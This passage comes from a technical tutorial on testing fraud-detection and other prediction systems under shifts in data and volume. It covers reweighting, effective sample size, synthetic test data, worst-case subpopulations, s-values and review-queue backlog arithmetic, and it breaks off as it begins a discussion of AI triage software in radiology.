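These results hold only if only the shares change. Covariate shift requires a constant P(Y | X), and label shift requires a constant P(X | Y). *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that covers both, which is that the distribution of all the other variables, given the variable whose shares change, must stay fixed.

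Weighting by channel therefore assumes more than covariate shift, namely that the amounts, hours, types of shop and fraud within each channel stay the same. A lockdown that brings new people online would break this assumption. The tester can divide the data more finely, for example by channel and customer age, but each group then has fewer cases.

Fraud is equally common in both channels in the running example, which avoids another complication. If it were more common online, raising the online share would also raise the overall fraud rate. Holding that rate at 2% would require changing the fraud rate within a channel, which breaks the assumption of covariate shift. It is better to let the overall rate rise and report how much of the damage comes from that increase.

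The weak point of label shift is its assumption that new frauds resemble old ones. González and colleagues give an example from ecology, where researchers count plankton in broad classes and an increase in one class often comes from a single species within it. Fraud may grow in the same way. Suppose that the 400 extra frauds all come from one new scam, of which the model catches only 40%. The system would then add 790 flags to the queue instead of 950, but it would miss 280 frauds instead of 120. A tester should therefore also try giving all the extra weight to one type of fraud at a time.

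### The statistical price

Reweighting makes a few cases count for a lot, which makes the estimate less certain. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, explains, this equals the actual number of cases when all weights are equal, and it drops towards 1 when a single weight dominates. Suppose the reference data contain 10,000 legitimate payments, 9,000 in-store and 1,000 online. Reweighting them to 60% in-store and 40% online gives

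n_eff = (9,000 × 0.667 + 1,000 × 4)² / (9,000 × 0.667² + 1,000 × 4²) = 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000

Half the information has gone, and larger shocks lose more:

| Online share | False-flag rate | All flags | Precision | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 650 | 24.6% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 6% | 748 | 21.4% | 9,000 |
| 30% | 7% | 846 | 18.9% | 6,923 |
| 40% | 8% | 944 | 16.9% | 5,000 |
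| 60% | 10% | 1,140 | 14.0% | 2,647 |
| 100% | 14% | 1,532 | 10.4% | 1,000 |

The formula is a rule of thumb that can overstate precision. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. In the running example they are correlated, because the online payments have large weights and more false flags. Calculating the uncertainty separately for each channel gives a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 88 flags a day, around the 8% false-flag rate. A sample of roughly 3,500 equally weighted payments would give the same precision, compared with the 5,000 that the formula suggests.

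Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula more generally because its result does not depend on the quantity being estimated. Weighted data that give an excellent estimate of one quantity can therefore be useless for another. If the reference data also include 200 frauds, only 20 of them online, those 20 carry 40% of the weight in any estimate of the detection rate. The effective number of frauds is 100, and the margin around the 80% detection rate is about 8 points. A tester who quoted the figure of 5,000 for the whole exercise would overstate how precisely the test measures missed fraud.

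Elvira and colleagues also warn that resampling hides the loss in effective sample size. After resampling, every case has the same weight, so the formula returns the full sample size even if the data consist of one case copied thousands of times. The tester should therefore calculate the effective sample size from the weights before drawing any cases. Keeping all 1,000 online payments and discarding in-store ones until the mix was right would avoid copies, but it would waste data, leaving only 2,500 payments.

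### When a group has too few cases

The best remedy is to label more real cases from the small group. Labelling another 1,000 online payments would raise the effective sample size at a 40% online share from 5,000 to 8,333, while another 10,000 in-store payments would raise it only to 5,588. Older records may help if the group hasn't changed much since. According to *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025), a technique called active testing selects which cases to label so that a small number gives an efficient and unbiased estimate.

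If no more real cases exist, the tester can generate artificial ones. Van Breugel and colleagues propose a method called 3S Testing, which trains a generative model on the real test data. The generative model learns the patterns in the data and produces new cases that follow them. To test a small group, it produces many cases with that group's characteristics. To simulate a shock, the tester draws the changed variable from its new distribution, and the generative model fills in the rest of each case. The tester then runs the original prediction model on the artificial cases. Training several generative models and comparing their results gives a range of uncertainty.

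Although the generator is trained only on the same scarce data, it can fill gaps in a small group by using patterns from the whole dataset. For example, if large purchases at night look much the same in shops and online, the in-store records can help to generate online ones. The generator will therefore be wrong wherever the small group differs from the rest of the data.

Van Breugel and colleagues shifted one variable at a time in five datasets and estimated the model's accuracy. Their estimates had an average error of 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points with synthetic data, compared with 15.9 to 25.1 with a form of resampling. However, the shifts covered each variable's entire range, so resampling often had very few real cases to draw on. For small groups defined by two characteristics, synthetic data reduced the average error from 20.3 points to 11.9, which is much better but still too large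 for choosing a threshold.

A more realistic trial used a real shift, from American to British cancer patients. The researchers trained their prediction models and generator on American records, then used limited information about British patients to estimate how well the models would work in Britain. Across seven models, these estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 18.0 for estimates from resampled American data and 25.8 for those from unchanged American data. The trial covered only one pair of countries.

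Later studies examined more closely when synthetic cases help. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) extends the comparison to 32 patient groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest scans. They measured its performance in each age and sex group with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real images in a small test set, the synthetic images gave an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for the real ones. In larger groups, the real images gave the smaller error, 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic ones.

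The comparison is less favourable to synthetic data than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues measured true performance on a larger set of 71,037 real images, at least 46,000 of which were also in the generator's training data. A hospital with only the small test set could not train such a generator, so it should not expect the same accuracy. The study also covers only one generator and one dataset, so the cut-off of 1,500 images may differ elsewhere.

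Generating more cases does not remove the uncertainty either. A tester could turn 20 online frauds into 100,000 and calculate a margin of a quarter of a percentage point around the detection rate, but the evidence would still come from 20 frauds. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard methods give invalid confidence intervals when they treat synthetic cases as real. Some special methods avoid this. Prediction-powered inference, for instance, uses a small set of true labels to correct the bias in a large set of predicted ones. But most of these methods need real cases with missing labels and do not work for wholly artificial ones.

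Kulynych and colleagues also point out that checking whether synthetic data help requires real data from the target population, and a lack of such data is often the reason for using synthetic data. They discuss training and statistical estimation, not simulation-based testing, but a fraud team would face the same difficulty. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, points out that a faithful generator reproduces any bias in its training data. If the bank's records contain only the online frauds that somebody noticed, the synthetic frauds will also be of the noticeable kind.

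Synthetic cases therefore seem most useful for finding groups that need more real labels. They are less suitable for setting a threshold. In the chest-scan study, the chance that an infected patient's image scored higher than a healthy one's was almost the same for real and synthetic images, at 0.9996 and 0.9985. But the best threshold was 0.24 on real images and 0.09 on synthetic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on real data and then keeping it fixed.

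### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A surge can also shift the scores while largely preserving their order, as happened with the Milan overload detector. Reweighting could not have revealed this weakness because the traffic records contained no labelled overloads. Hussain and colleagues created the milder surges that the detector missed by training a generator on normal traffic, multiplying the Internet activity in its output, and inserting the results into 40 cells.

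The researchers then compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Threshold | F1 on the milder surges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0% |
| New threshold only | about 0.18 | 67% |
| Retraining only | 0.5 | 86% |
| Retraining and new threshold | about 0.33 | 99% |

Changing the threshold is quick and recovered much of the performance. Retraining on difficult synthetic surges recovered more, but the results of the three runs had a standard deviation of 14 points. The figures for new thresholds are probably too high because each threshold was chosen on the test data. A tester can avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of the shifted cases and reporting results for the other half.

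On the milder surges, a version of the detector that also used calls and text messages scored an overloaded cell higher than a normal one only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing. No sensible threshold can fix a ranking that poor. Testers should therefore report both the errors at the current threshold and the quality of the ranking. A new threshold may be enough if only the errors have become worse, but the model needs retraining or replacing if the ranking has collapsed too.

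The retrained detector scored 100% on snapshots of surges but only 66.8% when the test also included normal traffic. The test data had 168 snapshots with a surge and 167 without. A detector that raised an alarm for the same 40 cells in every snapshot would also score exactly 66.8%, so the retrained detector may have learned only which cells the researchers had chosen to overload. It would have scored 100% on a test with only surges, which is why a shifted test set should always keep plenty of ordinary cases.

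It is also unclear how realistic the surges were. Hussain and colleagues compared the generator's output with real traffic using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions match. The distance was already 0.509 before they added any surge, not far below the 0.602 for traffic multiplied by 43.3. Some of the detector's failure may therefore come from differences between generated and real normal traffic. Running the detector on generated traffic without a surge, and on real traffic multiplied by between 2 and 5, would help separate this cause from the effect of the surge.

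## Searching for the mix on which the system does worst

Reweighting shows how a system performs on a mix that the tester has thought of. Testers tend to think of one attribute at a time, such as the share of online payments, but a model can be weak on a combination of attributes without being weak on any one of them. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into four equal groups: younger employees, older employees, younger self-employed people and older self-employed people. The model's error rate is 2% for younger employees and older self-employed people, and 14% for the other two groups. The error rate is then 8% for each age group and each type of work, so reweighting the data by age alone or by type of work alone would leave it at 8%. An advertising campaign that attracted mainly younger self-employed people would raise the overall error rate towards 14%.

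*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives a real example involving a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a common blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. The model's error varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together, but the separate results for age and for race did not show this.

Ten attributes with four values each give more than a million combinations, too many to check by hand. A computer can search for the worst mix instead, but the tester has to limit how far the search may go.

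### The worst-case subpopulation

Li and colleagues limit the search by size. The *worst-case subpopulation* is the part of the population, of at least a given size, on which the model does worst. The tester chooses the attributes Z that may define it and the smallest share of the population, α, that it may make up. A mix Q qualifies if the normal population P is a blend of Q and some remainder Q′:

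P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

The worst-case performance is the highest average loss on any mix that qualifies:

W_α = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)], where μ(Z) = E[loss | Z]

The loss can be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, or the cost of the decision in euros. μ(Z) is the average loss among cases that share the attributes Z.

An invented population of five groups shows how this works:

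| Group | Share of population | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 6% |
| C | 15% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 20% |
| E | 5% | 40% |

The average error rate is 8.9%. To find the worst 20% of the population, the tester takes groups in order of error rate, highest first, until they make up 20%. This takes in all of E, all of D and a third of C, with a combined error rate of (5 × 40 + 10 × 20 + 5 × 10) / 20 = 22.5%. The worst half also includes the rest of C and two-thirds of B, and has an error rate of 13.4%.

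Investors use the same calculation, under the name *conditional value-at-risk*, for the average loss in the worst α of outcomes. The equivalence is useful because it replaces a search over infinitely many mixes with a search for one number, η:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

The best η is the lowest error rate in the worst-case subpopulation. For the worst 20%, this is group C's error rate of 10%, and the formula again gives 10 + (0.05 × 30 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.2 = 22.5%.

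The size limit amounts to a cap on weights, because no case may count for more than 1/α times its normal weight. This helps in choosing α. Setting α to 25%, for example, covers the earlier shock in which each online payment got a weight of 4, and every other mix in which no kind of payment becomes more than four times as common. Li and colleagues suggest instead setting α to the size of the smallest group that the model must serve well. In the warfarin data, the rarest combination of race and an age of 50 or over made up 5% of patients.

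The choice of Z matters at least as much. If Z includes every detail of each case and its outcome, the search can pick out exactly the cases the system got wrong. With an average error rate of 8.9%, the worst 20% of cases would contain every error, giving a rate of 8.9 / 20 = 44.5%. Any other model with the same average would get the same result, so the search would add no information beyond the average error rate.

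Adding even just the outcome to Z can produce odd results. In the running example, when the search uses channel alone, the worst tenth of transactions is all the online ones, with an error rate of 14.1%. If the search can also use whether a payment is fraudulent, the worst tenth has an error rate of 15.2% and is one-fifth fraud, ten times the usual share.

In the running example, false alarms far outnumber missed frauds, so a search that counts all errors equally will mostly favor mixes that produce many false alarms. A bank that worries more about missed fraud should give it more weight in the loss before the search begins.

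### Why the estimate needs a correction

In the five-group example the error rates are known. Real reference data contain the loss on each case, but not μ(Z). They show whether the model was wrong about one 43-year-old who bought shoes online for 61 euros late on a Tuesday, not how often it is wrong about people like that. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the worst case in two stages:

1. Use part of the reference data to train a second model that predicts the loss from Z.
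2. Apply the second model to the rest of the data and average the highest α share of its predictions.

Any error in the second model carries over into the result. Such models often predict rates that are less extreme than the true ones. Suppose this one predicts error rates of 12%, 18% and 30% for groups C, D and E, when the true rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. The worst 20% of the population would seem to have an error rate of 19.5%.

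To correct this, Li and colleagues add the average gap between actual and predicted loss among the selected cases:

correction = (1/n) Σ τᵢ(ℓᵢ − μ̂(Zᵢ))

Here n is the number of cases in the second part of the data, ℓᵢ is the actual loss on case i, and μ̂(Zᵢ) is the predicted loss. The value of τᵢ is 1/α for selected cases and 0 for all others. In effect, the result is determined by the actual losses on the cases that the second model chooses. In the example, the correction is 3 points, which brings the estimate back to 22.5%.

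Statisticians call this *debiasing*. Li and colleagues also rotate the two parts of the data so that every case is used in both roles. They prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even when the second model's error shrinks more slowly, so a tester can attach a valid confidence interval to the estimate.

If the second model ranks the cases badly, the ones it selects won't be the worst, and even with the correction the estimate will be too low on average. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the second model failed to find the weakness. Measuring small subpopulations also takes many reference cases, since the worst 5% of 10,000 is just 500.

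### The certificate α*

It can be hard to say which size of group matters. The tester can instead fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest size at which the worst case is still acceptable:

α* = the smallest α for which W_α ≤ the tolerated loss

Li and colleagues call this a *certificate of robustness*. With a tolerance of 15%, α* in the five-group example is about 41%. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 41% of the population has an error rate of 15% or less, but some smaller ones do not. A low α* is good because only a small and unusual part of the population could have an error rate above the tolerance.

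The fraud-screening system does badly by this measure. With the usual amount of fraud, its reviewers can keep up if the model flags at most about 5.5% of legitimate payments. If Z is the channel, α* is about 66%. The worst two-thirds of normal traffic has an online share of about 15%, which is enough to use up the reviewers' spare capacity.

The certificate covers only the attributes in Z and assumes that μ(Z) stays the same. A new scam that the model rarely catches would change μ(Z) and void the certificate. Li and colleagues also estimate α* without the correction, so a second model that smooths out extremes can make a system look sturdier than it is. The smoothed predictions above would give an α* of 37% instead of 41%.

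### What the experiments found

The warfarin data covered 4,788 patients. Li and colleagues used every recorded feature as Z and compared four models, from plain linear regression to random forests. Earlier research had found that linear regression did as well as more complicated models on average, and Li and colleagues found that it also did about as well on the worst 5% of patients. All four models did badly on those patients, with losses up to six times the average. The simplest model is therefore a reasonable choice, but none of the four was safe for every patient.

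A second experiment tested whether the method could predict which model would handle a later shift best. Four models sorted satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. Li and colleagues evaluated them on images from 2003–2013, then on images from 2016–2018. One model was built on CLIP, which its developers had pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

| Model | Loss, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 |
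|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 61% | 2.84 | 56% | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 61% | 3.50 | 53% | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 2.44 | 59% | 2.94 | 51% | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 3.55 | 53% | 5.61 | 31% |

On the older images, the DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss, while the CLIP-based model had the lowest worst-case loss. The CLIP-based model then did best on the later images by every measure, with its largest lead in Africa. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have picked the best of the four models. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the researchers had included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found it robust.

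### Letting only one thing change

A search over many attributes may change all of them at once, although most real events leave many of them unchanged. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied how a hospital model that diagnoses sepsis would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently. A search over all the model's inputs found a worst case with a very different age distribution, which a new testing policy would not cause.

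Their method divides the variables into three sets. Some variables, F, keep their distribution, others, M, may shift, and the rest, R, respond to the first two as before:

P(F, M, R) = P(F) · P(M | F) · P(R | F, M)

Only the middle factor changes, so the search must take the same share of cases at every value of F. For the sepsis model, F contained the patients' demographics and whether they had sepsis, and M was whether a doctor had ordered the test.

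The restriction can change the result a lot. Suppose that in the running example half the legitimate payments come from younger customers, who make 16% of their payments online, and half from older ones, who make 4% online. An unrestricted search for the worst tenth selects only online payments, 80% of them from younger customers, and gives a false-flag rate of 14%. If the age mix has to stay the same, the search selects a tenth of each age group's payments. The payments selected from younger customers are all online, but older customers have only enough online payments to make up 40% of theirs. The false-flag rate is then 11%, which means 1,238 flags a day instead of 1,532.

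Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimates against a second hospital with similar patients. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital, which had data on 278,947 emergency visits, and for 23% at the second. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case subpopulation reached the same 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of that data. The model's estimated accuracy on this subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, well within the margin of error.

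This is rare evidence that a worst case can resemble a real hospital. But the researchers knew the second hospital's ordering rate when they chose the size, whereas a tester preparing for an unknown hospital would have to guess. Both hospitals also belonged to the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right 97.9% of the time.

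The search also helped explain the weakness. As it moved to smaller subpopulations on which the model did worse, the link between having sepsis and getting the test grew weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the testing rate did little harm. A hospital can act on this finding more easily than on a single worst-case number.

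Li and colleagues dispute Subbaswamy and colleagues' claim that this method is debiased, and say that the proof contains errors. They object to how the method handles the cut-off η, which Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate separately. Li and colleagues say this separate estimate needs its own correction. They instead obtain η by minimising the formula for W_α.

The original paper's appendix does address the cut-off. Raising η slightly increases the first term of the formula and reduces the second by the same amount, because exactly the required share of cases lies above the cut-off. Small errors in η should therefore cancel out without another correction. If that is right, the criticism is more about the rigour of the proof than about the estimates, although this step doesn't show that the rest of the proof is sound. A tester can avoid the question by choosing the worst cases with one half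 of the data and averaging the actual losses of the matching cases in the other half.

### Describing the shift with a few numbers

A search that holds some variables fixed can still produce an implausible result. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated version of the laboratory-test problem. Half the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, so the model learns to treat the order itself as a sign of disease. It classifies 75% of patients correctly.

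In the worst case for any subpopulation smaller than 27%, every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does. The model is then wrong about all the sick patients and most of the healthy ones, but no hospital would test patients this way.

Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a small set of numbers, δ, and call the permitted mixes a *parametric robustness set*. In the example, they change the log-odds of ordering a test:

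new log-odds = old log-odds + δ₀ + δ₁Y

Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ makes an additional change for the sick. For example, setting δ₀ to 1 and δ₁ to 0 raises the share tested from 27% to 50% among healthy patients and from 73% to 88% among sick ones.

They then tighten the limits in steps, as they imagine a developer doing with the help of doctors:

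| Permitted change | Worst case found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | All healthy patients get the test, no sick ones do | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody gets the test | 50% |
| The same δ for sick and healthy, with overall testing no lower than 30% | Both groups get fewer tests | 69% |

The same model can therefore look very poor or fairly robust, depending on the limits. The last row is the most useful for a hospital that expects a shortage of tests. However, Thams and colleagues propose showing doctors each worst case together with its loss, and the doctors might then reject scenarios because they make the model look bad. It would be safer to show them only the mix and reveal the accuracy after they have accepted or rejected that mix.

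Finding the worst δ is harder than reweighting to a known mix. The reweighted loss can have many separate peaks, and it becomes unreliable when a few cases get large weights. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g and the matrix H describe how the loss changes as δ moves away from zero. The tester can estimate both from ordinary data, and a computer can find the maximum quickly.

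They compared the quadratic method with a search by reweighting on a model that classified gender from synthetic faces, using 31 numbers to describe changes in attributes such as baldness and glasses. Across 100 trials, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered the model's accuracy from its normal 91.2% to an average of 87.4%, compared with 88.9% for reweighting. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of trials.

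The reweighting search also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it chose, putting it at 82.1%, nearly seven points below the true value. A search over noisy estimates tends to pick mixes that look bad partly by chance, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy in a worst case can be statistical error. Measuring accuracy on the chosen mix again with fresh data reveals this error. The quadratic method's estimate was off by only about one point, but the method becomes less accurate as shifts get larger, which limits its use for severe shocks.

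### The smallest shift that causes failure

A tester can also ask how little would have to change for the system to fail. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, designed a measure of this for statistical findings, such as whether a treatment helps. They look for the smallest change in the data's distribution that would reduce an estimate θ to zero:

s = max of exp(−D(P‖P₀)) over all P with θ(P) = 0

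P₀ is the original distribution, P is the shifted one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift would be enough, and a value of 0 means that no permitted shift would be. Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, but suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning.

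To test a decision system, θ can be the gap between the tolerated error rate and the actual one. For an average like this, the search again comes down to finding one number, λ. With the five groups and a tolerance of 15%,

s = min over λ of Σ p_g · exp(λ(μ_g − 15)) = 0.84

where p_g is each group's share and μ_g is its error rate in per cent. This is well above the warning level. The mix that causes the failure differs from the one behind α*, although both have an error rate of 15%:

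| Group | Error rate | Normal share | Share in the worst 41% | Share after the smallest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 40% | 0% | 28% |
| B | 6% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 36% | 14% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 24% | 15% |
| E | 40% | 5% | 12% | 20% |

The worst-case subpopulation caps every weight, so it makes groups C, D and E about 2.4 times as common and drops group A. This mix might fit a shock that drives the easiest customers away. The s-value has no such cap, so it quadruples group E and keeps some of every group. This mix looks more like a shock in which one kind of customer suddenly arrives in large numbers. Neither measure is better in general, and a tester who has both mixes can consider which one the business is more likely to face.

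In the running example, the smallest change in channel shares that fills the review queue gives an s-value of 0.99. By both measures, the system can absorb very little change in channel shares before the queue fills.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define *directional* s-values, which let only the distribution of chosen variables change. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but have almost the same regression line, with a slope of 0.5 and the same p-value. In the first dataset, the points scatter around a straight line, and the s-value is 0.465 for general shifts but 0 if only the distribution of the inputs changes. In the second, the points follow a curve, so adding more cases from its falling part could remove the upward slope, and the s-value is 0.63 for both kinds of shift.

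A fraud team could calculate a directional value separately for the channel, the hour and the amount. The variable with the highest value is the one to watch most closely and the one where better forecasts would help most.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Critics of these methods object that the worst case may never happen, as in the example where all the healthy patients get tests and the sick get none. Choosing a size for the subpopulation doesn't solve this, because a moderate size can still permit an absurd mix. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes a related point about s-values. If the data may shift in any way at all, a very small shift can usually reverse the sign of an estimate, so nearly every estimate would count as fragile.

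A pessimistic estimate can still be useful for comparing models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using every patient feature made the warfarin test extra conservative, but all four models faced the same conditions. The satellite test was similar, and its result also held on later images. The objection that the estimate is too pessimistic is much stronger when someone treats the worst case as a forecast, for example by hiring enough reviewers to handle it.

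The usual reply is to restrict the search, and the examples above suggest that this works. Holding the age mix constant reduced the worst false-flag rate from 14% to 11%, and limiting changes in testing raised the worst accuracy from 16% to 69%. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) likewise say in their tutorial, *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, that planners need "adverse but plausible" distributions instead of arbitrary worst cases.

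Cheng and colleagues build such distributions by changing the cases themselves as well as reweighting them. Adding a fixed amount to each day's demand, for example, can produce days busier than any on record, which reweighting old days cannot do. For a fraud model, however, a changed case's old label may no longer apply. Even if a payment of 50 euros was genuine, one of 5,000 euros from the same card could be fraud.

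Restrictions can also hide a real danger. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case will be too optimistic if the permitted shifts leave out important changes. The search is also limited by the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Similarly, if a bank doesn't record whether a customer is new, the search can't reveal that the model fails on new customers.

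It therefore seems best to ask what could cause the mix that a search returns. Shop closures would explain a day of only online payments. Criminals who try out thousands of stolen card numbers with small payments might well produce the day with one-fifth fraud. Those payments would hardly resemble the 200 frauds in an ordinary day's records, so the 15.2% error rate from the search would no longer apply. The tester would need labelled examples of that kind of attack before running the scenario.

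## Raising the volume: capacity, queues and backlog

Reweighting a test set and searching it for the worst mix both leave out time. With either method, a flagged fraud counts as caught whether a reviewer reads the flag in ten minutes or ten days. When volume rises, the delay between a prediction and the action that depends on it can make a system fail even if its model is as accurate as before.

### How a system fails with an accurate model

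A fraud score is useless if it arrives after the shop has handed over the goods. Many systems therefore set a time limit for the model, after which a simpler fallback rule decides, such as blocking only payments above 500 euros. Suppose that volume doubles in the running example, that the model times out on a tenth of payments, and that the fallback rule catches 30% of the fraud among them. The system would catch 75% of all fraud instead of 80%, missing 100 of the day's 400 frauds instead of 80. The model's statistics would look normal, because it would still catch 80% of the frauds it scored.

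Overload can also make inputs stale. Suppose a model uses the number of payments made on a card in the past hour, and a busy database updates that count every half hour instead of every minute. A thief's tenth payment in fifteen minutes may then look like the first. A test on stored data will not reveal this if the correct counts were filled in later.

Reviewers must either fall behind or skim. To keep up with 1,300 flags a day, they would have to give each one about half the usual time. If skimming made them overlook a quarter of the frauds, they would find 240 and release 80. If they worked carefully through 700 flags in order of arrival, they would find about 172 frauds that day and leave 148 waiting. Skimming finds more fraud on the day, but nobody reviews the released cases again. A tester who assumes that reviewers are equally careful at any speed will measure the delay but miss the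 frauds released by mistake.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed quotas

If the bank replaced the fixed threshold in the running example with a quota of 650 flags a day for the highest-scoring payments, a normal day would look the same. The two rules differ when volume doubles:

| | Normal day | Double volume, fixed threshold | Double volume, quota of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 200 | 400 | 400 |
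| Flags | 650 | 1,300 | 650 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 320 | about 265 |
| Frauds not flagged | 40 | 80 | about 135 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 24.6% | about 41% |
| Flags waiting at the end of the day | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The quota figures assume that the scores of fraudulent and legitimate payments follow two normal curves of equal width. If the scores did not separate fraud from false alarms at all among the 1,300 payments above the old threshold, the quota would catch only 160 frauds.

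With a quota, the queue stays short and precision rises, but the number of frauds that nobody will ever look at has more than tripled. A manager who watches only queue length and precision would think the system had improved.

Even so, the quota may be better during the surge. If payments go through while their flags wait, the fixed threshold stops only the frauds that reviewers reach that day, about 172, compared with 265 under the quota. If the bank holds flagged payments until someone reviews them, the threshold stops all 320, but about 450 legitimate customers are still waiting at the end of the day. A tester therefore needs to know what happens to a payment while its flag is in the queue. Reviewing the highest scores first would combine some advantages of both methods, although low-scoring flags could wait for weeks.

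### The arithmetic of queues

*Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by capacity:

ρ = λ / μ

Here λ is the number of cases arriving per unit of time, and μ is the number the system can handle in that time. In the running example, ρ is 650 / 700, or 93%.

The simplest formula for the average wait comes from a model with a single server, which could be a computer or a person. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, use it as the starting point for a study of hospital scans. In this model, the probability that n cases are in the system is ρⁿ(1 − ρ), which gives an average of ρ / (1 − ρ) cases. Little's law states that the average number of cases in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each spends there. Dividing by λ therefore gives an average time of 1 / (μ − λ), and subtracting the handling time,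 1 / μ, leaves the wait:

W = ρ / (μ − λ)

If we model the review team as one very fast reviewer who works eight hours a day, the average wait is about 4 minutes at 600 flags a day, 9 minutes at 650 and 47 minutes at 690. The last 40 flags add far more delay than the 50 before them because the wait depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that the server takes cases in order of arrival. It also assumes that no case leaves the queue unhandled and that conditions have been stable for a long time. Real systems meet some of these assumptions better than others. In a Chicago hospital, an exponential curve fitted the gaps between scans during working hours almost perfectly, but fitted the reading times for some kinds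 of scan much less well.

Above 100% utilisation, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing and has no long-run average. The tester then needs only subtraction and division:

backlog = (surge arrivals − capacity) × length of surge

recovery time = backlog / (capacity − normal arrivals)

If volume in the running example doubles for three days, flags reach 1,300 a day, which is 600 more than the reviewers can handle, so the backlog after three days is 1,800. Someone whose payment is flagged at the end of the surge waits about two and a half days if reviewers take the oldest flags first. Once volume returns to normal, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 50 flags a day, so clearing it takes 36 days.

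With a capacity of 800, the backlog would be 1,500 and would clear in 10 days. This 14% increase in capacity cuts the recovery time by 72%, mostly because it triples the spare places on ordinary days. If the 100 extra places were available only during the surge, clearing the backlog would still take 30 days, so managers who send temporary staff home when the surge ends lose most of the benefit.

The 36 days are an average. With the day-to-day variation assumed earlier for the running example, the actual time could easily be a week shorter or longer. A second surge in those five weeks would add to the remaining queue.

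The same arithmetic settles the question left open by the November sale, which lasts four days:

| Size of the increases | Flags a day | Backlog after four days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 935 | 940 | 19 |
| Full | 1,269 | 2,276 | 46 |
| Twice | 2,084 | 5,536 | 111 |

The mildest version stays well within the limit of 1,400 flags but fails the test because some of the backlog remains after 14 days. With a fifth of the reviewers off sick, capacity is 560 flags a day. Even a normal day brings 650, so the backlog would grow until the reviewers returned.

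### When the model decides who waits

Some systems use a model only to reorder the queue. In radiology, *AI triage* software looks for signs of an urgent disease and moves the scans it flags to the front. This adds no capacity, so other patients wait longer.

Thompson and colleagues, who work mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, calculated how much time such software saves. Their basic model has one radiologist who needs an average of 10 minutes per scan and interrupts other work whenever a flagged scan arrives. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and that the software flags 95% of them and 11% of everyone else. The model then gives these average waits, in minutes:

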